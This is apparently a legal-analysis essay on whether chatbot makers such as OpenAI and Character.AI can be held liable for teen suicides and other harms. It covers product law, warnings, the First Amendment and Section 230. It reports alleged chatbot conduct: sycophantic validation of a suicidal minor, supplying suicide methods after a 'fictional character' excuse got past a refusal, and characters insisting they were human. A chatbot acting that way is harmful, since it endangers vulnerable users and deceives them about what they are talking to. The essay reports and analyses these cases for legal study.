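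Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), though McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see a shift toward treating it as a product. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial judge found Facebook closer to a service because it connects its users. That same year, a federal judge in California handling the social media addiction suits examined the platforms' features one by one instead of classifying each platform as a whole. The reasoning in *Jacobs* gives OpenAI limited help, since ChatGPT doesn't connect a person using it alone to other users.

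Conway based her answer on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver sued the company, alleging that its app had distracted the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas expressed in it. Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. She objected to what the characters said about sex and suicide, but also to the app's design, which didn't confirm ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations ultimately harmed the boy, "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

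The comparison with Lyft is weaker than it seems, because the Lyft app could have distracted a driver whatever it displayed, whereas in Garcia the alleged danger came partly from the words themselves. A plaintiff can recast almost any complaint about content as a complaint about the design that allowed it. The post on Eric Goldman's blog calls the line between defects in an app and ideas in it "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

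Goldman is right about some features and wrong about others. A plaintiff can describe a missing age check, or a system that never ends a conversation, without quoting the chatbot. A humanlike manner is harder to separate from the chatbot's words, and a habit of agreeing with people exists only in those words. Conway's test therefore works best for plaintiffs who complain about the parts of the product furthest from the model's trained behavior, which are also the parts that someone at the company most clearly chose.

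Calling the app a product can also make its suppliers liable. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) also highlights this part of the ruling. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and later supplied the computing power Character.AI needed to run. Goldman's fear that any company licensing a model to an app maker could now be strictly liable for the app goes a little too far, because the rule Conway applied requires either that the component itself be defective or that its maker have played a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result.

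No appeals court has reviewed any of this. In July 2025, Conway refused to certify her ruling for an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the settlement ended the case.

### OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service

In the California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service." It went further in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting. It argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argued that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

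Other chatbot companies have made similar arguments. Character Technologies told Conway that product liability law does not cover "a service like C.AI" or "intangible content and ideas", as quoted by George Mason University (2026). Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's outputs are unsuited to product liability claims because they change.

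A ladder leaves the factory in a fixed form that an engineer can examine later, whereas ChatGPT stays on OpenAI's computers, where the company can change it at any time, and composes each answer for one person on request. Its work looks more like a tutor's, and the law generally holds tutors liable only for carelessness.

Garcia's lawyers criticized this kind of argument as "all or nothing". They said Character.AI might have some aspects of a service but also had many aspects of a product. Conway cited a recommendation in a Florida case against the dating app Grindr that listed several product aspects: the company had designed the app, put it on the market, advertised it and earned money from it. The parties ended that case before a judge adopted the recommendation, so it carries little authority, but OpenAI has done all of these things with ChatGPT. The comparison with a tutor also has a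 weakness, because strict liability developed for mass-market goods and OpenAI gives the same model, with the same tendencies, to an enormous number of people.

OpenAI's position is stronger in the shooting cases than in the Raines' case. If ChatGPT gave the Florida shooter accurate facts, his victims are close to suing over information, which courts have long kept out of product law. The Raines object more to how ChatGPT works. Conway tied her answer to the nature of the claim, so a judge who followed her could find that ChatGPT is a product in one lawsuit and not in another. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the question as whether the design "behaves like something that product liability law already regulates". The European Union has avoided much of this argument by including software in its legal definition of a product.

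### Two tests for a defective design

Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families must show that its design is defective. The California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to do this in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a high-lift loader operator hurt by falling lumber.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product has a defective design if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee.

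Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the danger of the design against its benefits. It considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. In California, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The court shifted the burden partly because the manufacturer knows most about the technical questions. That reason applies even more strongly to a chatbot than to a loader, since an outside engineer can at least take a loader apart to examine it.

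A plaintiff can win under either test, and the Raines rely on both in their original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). Under Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which some other states follow, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it left the product "not reasonably safe". This rule is harder on plaintiffs because they normally have to prove that such an alternative existed, which may require expensive experts when the harm comes from trained behavior. Florida's Supreme Court declined to require proof of an alternative design in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test.

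OpenAI may argue that California juries should not apply the consumer-expectations test to chatbots. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car's wheel and floor behaved in a crash, the California Supreme Court limited the test to products whose minimum safety ordinary users can judge from everyday experience. Few people know how safe a language model can be made. But the Raines ask only whether a reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then give him suicide instructions during a crisis. A jury could probably answer that without hearing how language models are trained.

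### The features the Raines blame

The Raines blame ChatGPT's memory, its humanlike manner, its tendency to agree with users, and its failure to end conversations about self-harm. The tests apply quite differently to each of these.

OpenAI turned memory on by default and presented it as a convenience, and Adam left it on. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI* complaint, ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". An ordinary user expects a program with memory to recall that he likes jiu-jitsu. He might also expect it to become more careful after weeks of suicidal messages, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT assumed innocent intent each time. Under the risk-utility test, memory itself has obvious benefits, and removing it would make a slow decline harder to detect. The Raines' better argument is that OpenAI used Adam's history to personalize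 replies but failed to use it to protect him.

The humanlike manner includes phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "I understand", which the Raines say a teenager may mistake for real care. By 2025 most users expected a chatbot to sound friendly, so a friendly tone alone probably doesn't fail the consumer-expectations test. But advertising can change what people expect. According to Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, Character.AI marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive", which makes it harder for the company to blame a child for treating one as alive. Under the risk-utility test, the jury would have to weigh the risk that a boy like Adam comes to rely on the chatbot against what users would lose if it sounded more like a machine. Many would enjoy it less, and some lonely people might lose real comfort.

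A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is easier to attack as a defect. Consumers don't expect a homework helper to validate a plan to die, and flattery that makes answers less true has little benefit. OpenAI has said something similar itself, and the Raines quote its admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was explaining the update of late April 2025, and Adam died on April 11, before that update. To use the admission, the Raines would need to show that the version he talked to had the same fault.

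The Raines' most concrete evidence is the lack of a cutoff. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing stopped the conversations. An ordinary parent might well expect the product to intervene after 23 such high-confidence flags. The Raines also cite the product's copyright blocks, which suggest that OpenAI was already using a safer design elsewhere in the product.

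The Raines' copyright comparison is weaker than they suggest. In the example they quote, a user asks for the full text of a book and ChatGPT apologizes and declines, but it does not end the conversation. By the Raines' own account, ChatGPT also resisted one of Adam's questions about suicide methods until he said he was building a fictional character. They need a refusal that holds after an excuse like that. Their figures also suggest that detection was unreliable, since the system gave a self-harm score of zero to his last photograph, which showed how he planned to die.

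Wrongly refusing someone a song lyric does little harm, but abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager in the middle of the night might do a great deal. A design that withheld information about suicide methods and kept urging the teenager to contact someone who could help would be easier to defend under the risk-utility test than one that simply ended the conversation.

OpenAI could plausibly defend each feature on its own, so the Raines stress the cumulative effect. They say Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025 and eventually exchanged more than 650 messages with it in a day. A chatbot that remembers everything, sounds like a friend, takes the user's side and never stops could be more dangerous than those features would seem separately.

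### Why the Raines deny it was an accident

The Raines' lawyers call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and say it was no glitch. They don't claim that an engineer wrote the replies or wanted him to die. In terms of the cases about Martin, they accuse OpenAI of tolerating a danger and of creating it as a side effect of wanting users to come back.

Strict liability doesn't require the plaintiffs suing OpenAI to prove that the harm was the predictable result of a deliberate choice. But predictability helps them prove proximate cause, and a deliberate choice supports their claim for punitive damages, in which they allege that OpenAI acted with conscious disregard for the safety of vulnerable minors.

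In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines support the accusation by alleging that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Raines also say that OpenAI's Model Spec gave ChatGPT contradictory instructions, telling it to refuse self-harm requests but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant.

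National Law Review questions whether a trained model fits the usual analysis of design, because no particular piece of programming produces a given reply. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why such a system does what it does. This is a good objection to the claim that OpenAI designed a particular sentence, but it is weaker against the Raines' claim about long conversations, because a company can measure how often a model fails without knowing why.

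OpenAI apparently tested GPT-4o in longer conversations after its launch. According to the Raines, the model scored 100% on a self-harm test when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in longer exchanges. They take these figures from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, and infer that before the launch it had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single questions. If so, those tests were quite unlike Adam's conversations with the model. The later result shows what OpenAI could have found out before the launch, though it doesn't prove that anyone there knew.

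The lawyers overreach when they say that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed". By their own account, the Model Spec required it to refuse self-harm requests and offer crisis resources. They can argue that it failed to do so because its instructions conflicted, but that would still mean it wasn't working exactly as designed.

### What a company must warn about, and whom

Even if a court finds that the chatbot's design isn't defective, OpenAI could be liable for failing to warn adequately about its dangers. A company's knowledge matters more for this claim than for a design defect claim. In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" from the science available when it sold the product. The company therefore had no duty to warn of harmful behavior that was unforeseeable, such as the change in Martin's answers about lithium after training on gardening.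 The duty may still cover behavior that the company could have found if it had looked.

The Raines argue that OpenAI did know. They cite its moderation data, warnings from its safety staff, and Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". The remark shows that Altman recognized a general risk to teenagers, but not that he knew GPT-4o would discuss suicide methods with one.

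A warning also has to reach someone who would act on it. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a plaintiff can't blame a warning's wording if she never read it or already knew the danger. The defendants said Garcia hadn't alleged that she routinely read software warnings or restricted her son's use of technology, but Conway found no authority requiring her to allege that. At that stage, it was enough for Garcia to say she would have kept him off the app had she known its dangers. Goldman asks whether she ever used the service herself, since otherwise she might not have seen a warning inside it.

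The same problem would come up if the Raines' case went to trial. A notice on the sign-up screen would have reached Adam, who came for help with schoolwork and might have clicked past it. The Raines say OpenAI owed warnings to families as well as users, because parents couldn't see the conversations and had no reason to suspect them. To inform a parent, the company would have to do more, such as link a child's account to an adult's. The Raines want the court to order parental controls, parental consent and prominent warnings about dependency.

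Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI argued Adam misused ChatGPT, violated its terms of service and ignored repeated suggestions to seek help. Breaking the terms doesn't settle whether OpenAI is liable, because product law covers uses a company can reasonably foresee, and it is easy to foresee a distressed teenager confiding in a friendly chatbot. The suggestions to seek help are a better defense, since they appeared when they were relevant. The Raines answer that these suggestions created a false impression of safety while ChatGPT went on discussing suicide.

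The Raines wanted warnings that a user may become dependent, that the safety features may fail or be easy to get around, and that minors face special risks. A general disclaimer that AI can make mistakes would not cover most of these risks. The chatbot may also undermine the disclaimer, as Garcia alleged that many Character.AI characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Under the third Restatement, a company cannot substitute a warning for a safer design that it could reasonably have adopted.

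### Could one bad conversation be a manufacturing defect?

A company might say that its chatbot works well for nearly everyone and that a conversation like Adam's was a rare failure. That would be an awkward defense because it sounds like a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked rung on one ladder, and a plaintiff who alleges a manufacturing defect doesn't have to show that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. In California, the plaintiff's lawyer could rely on the "intended result" definition and compare the transcript with the Model Spec.

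The Raines didn't claim a manufacturing defect, and there are good reasons to avoid that claim. A lawyer suing over a ladder's cracked rung can compare the ladder with a sound one from the same line. Chatbot users generally share one model, which usually picks each word partly at random, so two users who type the same question may get different answers. One may get a bad reply and the other a good one, even though the chance of a bad reply was the same for both. If GPT-4o failed about a quarter of the tests in long conversations, comparing copies of the model wouldn't reveal the fault.

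The Model Spec is also a poor blueprint. A drawing of a ladder specifies the thickness of each rung, which an inspector can measure. The Model Spec has no such measurements, and OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully match it. If every departure from such a document were a manufacturing defect, a company could turn its design failures into manufacturing defects just by writing that it wanted the product to be safe, which would give it a reason to write less.

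The theory would fit if OpenAI had accidentally sent some users to a server where the self-harm filter was switched off. It fits the sycophantic update of April 2025 less well, because the fault was in the new model itself rather than in a few copies of it.

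## The view that chatbot output is protected speech

A judge could accept that ChatGPT is a defective product and still dismiss a suit over its output on First Amendment grounds. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) it has also limited the damages courts can award against speakers in private lawsuits. A First Amendment defense could defeat both negligence and strict liability claims. In Garcia's case, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of her tort claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

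The First Amendment doesn't protect every use of words. People can still be liable for defamation, fraud, threats and incitement. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) limits incitement to speech that is directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. The incitement exception is nearly useless to someone suing over emergent behavior, because nobody at the company directed the chatbot's words to producing lawless action.

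### Songs, games and television stunts

People who blame a song, a game or a broadcast for a death have nearly always lost in American courts. The most important precedent for the ChatGPT cases is *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (Croskey, 1988). John McCollum, who was 19, shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, and his family sued Osbourne and his record company, CBS. A California appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit on a demurrer, holding that the First Amendment barred it because nothing in the songs amounted to incitement. Judge Schulman would have to follow this decision or explain why chatbots are different.

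In *Watters v. TSR*, a mother sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons after her son's suicide, claiming he had become so absorbed in the game that he lost touch with reality. Some families now make similar claims about chatbots. A federal trial court in Kentucky ruled in 1989 that the First Amendment protected the game's publications. The appeals court affirmed the result but relied on Kentucky tort law, declining to extend strict liability to words or pictures, so only the trial court's decision is a free-speech precedent.

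The same is largely true of the mushroom case. Sneed (1991), in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, rejected the readers' product and negligence claims, holding that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. He cited free-speech values as a reason not to create such a duty, but he was interpreting tort law. OpenAI could cite his opinion in the suits over medical advice, since the book was wrong and the publisher still won. But Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, and OpenAI can't say that about a reply its own model composed.

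The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, lists other examples. An 11-year-old partially blinded himself copying a stunt from the Mickey Mouse Club, a 13-year-old hanged himself imitating one from The Tonight Show, and a 14-year-old died trying something he had read about in Hustler. In each case, the First Amendment prevented liability. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to hold broadcasters responsible for a boy's claimed addiction to television violence.

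### The right to listen

Unlike those works, the chatbot's sentences had no human author. Character Technologies therefore relied on its users' rights instead of its own. It argued that the First Amendment protects listeners' right to receive speech "regardless of its source", in a brief quoted by the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

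*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) gives that argument some support. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The ruling rested on the First Amendment rights of the Americans who received the mail, since the foreign governments that sent it had none to assert. By the same reasoning, a user may have a right to read a chatbot's reply even if no one with First Amendment rights wrote it. Calvert (2025) points out in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* that this approach lets a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking.

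Eric Goldman thinks the speech defense is strong, but he writes on his blog that it makes him "extremely uncomfortable" to celebrate a right to receive words when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and used them to harm himself. The defense is easier to accept as protection for the chatbot's other users, because a court order or a large enough verdict would also change what they can read.

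A woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder, as Martin did, has good reason to ask a chatbot how people stop taking it if the drug is damaging her kidneys. If the company might owe millions whenever someone stops lithium and comes to harm, but earns nothing extra when a frank answer helps, its safest policy is to refuse to discuss the subject. It would have the same reason to refuse a novelist writing about suicide, or a man trying to understand why his father killed himself. The "reasonable care" standard doesn't specify which of these conversations the company may allow, and a jury will decide that years later, after hearing about the one that ended in a death.

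Courts have taken this worry seriously for other media. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a girl sued NBC because other minors allegedly copied an assault from one of its films. The California Court of Appeal thought that making broadcasters liable would obviously chill speech. Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and that a jury shouldn't decide whether the portrayal was unreasonable.

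Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that chatbot output is speech, not conduct, and that the country is better off treating it that way than letting the government determine what AI may say. If the output weren't speech, a legislature could presumably ban chatbots from criticizing the governor. That is a strong reason to protect the output from censorship, but it doesn't show that a company should never pay for an injury its chatbot causes.

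### What Conway decided about speech

Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a drinking-age law on behalf of young men. But the company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech, and "at this stage" she was "not prepared" to hold that it was.

Character Technologies compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects under *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway said the company had not explained how the two were alike, though she didn't reject the comparison. In her view, speech has to be expressive, and she wanted to know what made words "strung together" by a language model expressive.

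Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. Barrett thought a platform expresses itself when people decide which messages to exclude and an algorithm carries out their decision. She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which posts are hateful, because perhaps no human has then chosen to exclude any particular view. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's second example.

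The more emergent a reply is, the more this reasoning weakens the company's claim that its own right to speak protects the reply. For example, OpenAI said that its sycophantic update of April 2025 was a mistake, so it would have trouble arguing in court that the flattery was its message. But the users' right to listen doesn't depend on anyone having a message, so Barrett's question leaves that part of the defense mostly unaffected.

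Conway did not hold that the output is unprotected. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from one of Garcia's law firms, gave that impression by listing as one takeaway from the order that the outputs "are not protected speech". The company could have raised the defense again once there was evidence, but the settlement prevented that.

FIRE (2025) asked Conway to let an appeals court review her order immediately. Its brief made several objections:

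- Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts that weren't before the court, and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different.
- Developers choose the training material and the feedback, and those choices shape the output, much as the organizers of a parade express something by choosing who marches.
- Users help create the output with their prompts.
- People already sue AI companies for defamation, which makes no sense unless the output is speech.

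Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, objected to the idea that giving each user what he wants makes the output less expressive. Disney may choose everything in a superhero film to please ticket buyers, she notes in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, but the film is still speech. She finds it hard to imagine anything more expressive than words written to answer a particular person's questions. She also points out that Conway herself, when ruling on the product claim, distinguished defects in the app from "ideas or expressions" within it.

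FIRE is right that Barrett's remarks don't bind anyone, though the majority in *Moody* also declined to rule on feeds that respond only to users' behavior. FIRE's defamation argument is also convincing, but it helps plaintiffs almost as much as defendants because it shows that words can be speech and still make someone liable.

The argument about training is weaker. FIRE says that developers train a model to construct "the outputs that the developer intends", but OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully match the Model Spec. A company that adopted FIRE's account would also help the families prove that it designed the harmful replies.

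The families' lawyers have a similar problem. Matthew Bergman told Bloomberg Government that generative AI is "unhooked to human intervention", but in the ChatGPT cases he blames "deliberate design decisions". He can reconcile the two claims by saying that OpenAI deliberately built a system that produces sentences no person chose. In Garcia's case, a law clinic at the University of Colorado filed a brief that makes the first claim. According to TLPC's summary, the brief says the output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because the model generates it statistically.

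Later courts will probably treat chatbot output as speech, at least for the sake of its readers. Otherwise, it seems they would struggle to stop a state from dictating a chatbot's politics. Such a ruling wouldn't end the families' suits, though, because courts have sometimes made people pay damages for what they said.

### When words have led to liability

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers raced after him on the freeway, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, saying the First Amendment doesn't permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

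*Weirum* helps the families because the station was liable for creating a foreseeable risk of a crash, even though it hadn't intended one. Croskey said that Osbourne, unlike the station, wasn't liable because he had recorded his songs years earlier and hadn't urged particular listeners to do anything in real time. A chatbot does interact with particular people in real time, so Croskey's reasoning may count against OpenAI. The families should probably make this their main answer to *McCollum*. OpenAI could reply that the station's employees planned the contest and knew what the disc jockey was saying, while nobody at OpenAI read the conversation in time to intervene.

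*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a manual for contract killers. A man followed many of its instructions when he murdered three people in Maryland, and their relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting him. For the purposes of its motion, the publisher conceded that it intended to help criminals, and a federal appeals court let the suit proceed. *Rice* shows that the First Amendment doesn't protect every set of instructions, but the publisher's conceded intent decided the case. OpenAI would never concede such intent, and no plaintiff could plausibly prove it about a reply that came out of training.

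The criminal case *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) is a closer comparison. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had used texts and phone calls to press her boyfriend to kill himself. The conviction required reckless conduct rather than an intent to kill, and the court rejected her free-speech defense. But Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was about to do. A company that is reckless about what its product will say to suicidal people in general is reckless in a different way, and no court has yet equated the two.

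### Sorting five claims

Bambauer calls the speech analysis in Conway's order flawed but accepts her ruling on products. According to Bambauer, Conway avoided the defense that media companies usually raise in design cases, because she allowed claims about missing age checks and controls but excluded the conversations themselves. This approach works only if courts can distinguish design from content.

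In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), families said that video games had injured players by addicting them, and that the companies could have fixed the defective features without changing any content. A federal court in Illinois doubted this. It compared the families' argument to ordering authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers, on the theory that moving a chapter heading doesn't change the book. But the comparison doesn't cover every decision a chatbot company makes. For example, a company can check its users' ages without changing what the chatbot says.

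**No age check.** A company could add an age check without changing its chatbot's replies to adults. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the First Amendment forbids the government to require age authentication online, so an app can't be defective for lacking it. That claim was too strong even in May 2025, and the next month the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sites with a lot of sexual material, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. A site for sexual role-play looks more like those sites than a homework helper does, so OpenAI has a better argument here than Character Technologies had. Age checks also burden adults, who may not want to show identification before asking about an illness.

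A session limit that pauses every conversation after three hours applies regardless of topic, and courts are usually more willing to uphold rules that don't depend on what someone is saying. But the Raines' strongest evidence concerns a different kind of limit. They want ChatGPT to stop conversations about self-harm, which requires looking at the words. OpenAI could argue that this rule restricts speech because of its subject. The Raines could answer that they are asking only that OpenAI act on its own self-harm scores.

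**A flattering tone.** The design feature at issue in this claim is also the content of the output. People have a right to flatter, and many readers pay for horoscopes and self-help books that flatter them. The plaintiff's best approach is to attack the training reward, a number that engineers chose, and argue that OpenAI could change it without banning any idea. FIRE would reply that the choice of reward is itself expressive. That seems doubtful when the reward is a tally of thumbs-up clicks, because OpenAI wasn't trying to communicate anything by adding it. But making the chatbot less agreeable would still change the words users receive, so their right to listen is still at stake. This is the hardest of the five claims to predict.

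A claim that a chatbot validated a user's delusion objects to particular replies, such as telling a man that his mother is plotting against him. A jury has to judge which beliefs are delusions, and it could get that wrong about an unpopular religion or a strange but true story of corruption. On the other hand, the chatbot answers one person who has described his situation, as a therapist would, and a therapist who carelessly encouraged a patient's delusion couldn't expect the First Amendment to defeat a malpractice suit. But a therapist has taken on a professional duty, while OpenAI would deny having one. The claim would depend less on the jury's view of the user's beliefs if the conversation contained clear warning signs, such as the user saying he had stopped sleeping and been chosen for a mission.

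**Supplying dangerous information.** Courts have protected accurate information most firmly, and *Winter* protected a publisher even when the information was wrong. OpenAI relies on this protection in the suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT supplied factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the attack says the First Amendment can't shield the company's conduct. News coverage through early December 2026 includes no ruling on the point.

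Information loses some of that protection when someone gives it to a person who has said he will use it to kill himself. Mary Anne Franks of George Washington University told Bloomberg Government that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Minnesota's Supreme Court considered such a law in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a case about a former nurse who gave suicidal people advice online. The court struck down the bans on encouraging and advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, which could cover instructions to a particular person. Under that reasoning, the instructions alleged in the Raines' complaint would be easier to punish than the alleged sympathy. But the Minnesota law required intent, so it raises the same difficulty as *Rice*.

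Only the age check and the general session limit are clearly matters of design, and neither has much to do with emergent behavior. If courts allowed only claims about these two features, companies would avoid liability for much of the behavior that training produces. Families might also be pushed to blame a missing age check for a death when they believe the cause was what the chatbot told their child.

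### What the social media cases add

Courts began separating design from content earlier, in suits against social media companies. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men killed in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. They alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. Snap invoked Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. A federal appeals court in California rejected the defense because the parents were suing Snap over the filter it had made, not over anything a user had posted.

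Infinite scroll is harder to separate from content, since it keeps users online only if there is content to scroll through. Twenty-nine states still sued Meta over it in 2023, alleging that the company had designed infinite scroll, push notifications and recommendation algorithms to keep children online, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026). Four of those states went to trial in Oakland in August 2026, and Meta settled in the second week.

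ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that Meta agreed, in a deal with 48 states, to pay up to $18 billion and change how its platforms work. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure. New Mexico wasn't part of the deal because it had already won in March 2026, when a jury found thousands of violations, which carried a penalty of $375 million. That month, a Los Angeles jury also found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child.

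These results show that juries can accept a case about design and that a rich defendant may pay a great deal to settle one. They are much weaker evidence about the speech defense. A settlement doesn't decide any legal question, and Meta disagrees with the New Mexico verdict. New Mexico also accused Meta of concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation, so that verdict wasn't only about addictive features.

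Chatbots also differ from Instagram in a way that helps both plaintiffs and companies. Users write most of what appears on Instagram, so a plaintiff can challenge the scrolling feature without challenging the posts. With a chatbot, the company's model writes the replies, so a complaint about what keeps users talking soon becomes a complaint about the replies. But because its model writes them, the company can't blame the content on its users.

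Judges have disagreed about whether platforms can be required to limit users' time. In 2023, the federal judge handling the social media addiction suits held that Section 230 barred a claim that platforms should limit the length of sessions by default, because the limit would restrict what they publish. She let claims about age checks and parental controls proceed. In August 2026, ABC News reports, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict its AI chatbots, display warnings and pay another $567 million. If an appeals court upholds the time limits, families suing over chatbots will have a useful precedent for arguing that chatbots should have them too.

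### Why Section 230 fits chatbots badly

Under Section 230, no one may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. That definition covers a person who posts on Facebook, but it is difficult to apply to the reply about Adam Raine's brother, which no person had written before ChatGPT produced it. OpenAI trained the model and ran it on its own computers, so it seems at least partly responsible for creating the reply.

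OpenAI could argue that the model learned from other people's text and was responding to Adam's prompts. Courts have sometimes protected services that only give users neutral tools, unless the service contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. But a model that composes a new paragraph contributes more than a blank text box does, and a company that denied this would in effect be claiming that nobody wrote the harmful part.

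Chatbot companies seem aware of the problem. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had yet invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that courts have handled the first disputes over conversational AI under ordinary rules of negligence, product liability and defamation. The firm worked for the defense in Garcia's case, which gives some weight to its conclusion that companies may face more legal risk from design than from publishing.

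The statute may still matter in narrower situations. If a chatbot searches the web and reproduces a post from a suicide forum word for word, the post's author provided the information. Google's AI Mode can put links and extracts from other sites next to text generated by Gemini, and Google would have a much better defense for the extracts than for Gemini's text. Character.AI's users write descriptions of the characters they create, so the company might blame a user who designed an abusive character, though probably not for all of the character's later output.

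The two defenses can also conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let some claims proceed over an algorithm that had steered harmful videos to a child, reasoning that a personalized feed could be TikTok's own creation. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), as Quinn Emanuel notes. Where courts follow *Anderson*, a company that calls its chatbot's replies its own expression gives up the argument that someone else provided them. Character Technologies avoided this conflict by relying on users' right to listen, which did not require it to tell Conway whose words the replies were. Goldman suspects that this is partly why the company chose that defense.

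## The view that companies should pay only for carelessness

A chatbot company may lose its free-speech defense and be unable to use Section 230, even though it took every precaution known in the field. On one view, that company should owe an injured user nothing. A jury would ask what a careful developer would have done, and the company would pay only if it had done less.

The best argument for this view is that training can make harmful replies rarer, but no developer knows how to rule them out. Suppose a company took every known precaution and got the rate down to one harmful reply in ten million conversations. If people had a billion conversations a day with its chatbot, a hundred would still go wrong every day, and it is hard to say what the company should have done differently.

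We also tolerate a lot of carelessness from people. Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* points out that careless speech has always been very common, because people often give bad advice or wrong information. If a friend had told Martin, "You know your own mind better than anyone," Martin probably couldn't have made the friend pay for his broken legs.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that long-standing general principles, including those of tort law, can govern new technologies without special rules. This argument favors negligence over a new AI statute, but it is less helpful for choosing between negligence and strict product liability, since both are already existing law.

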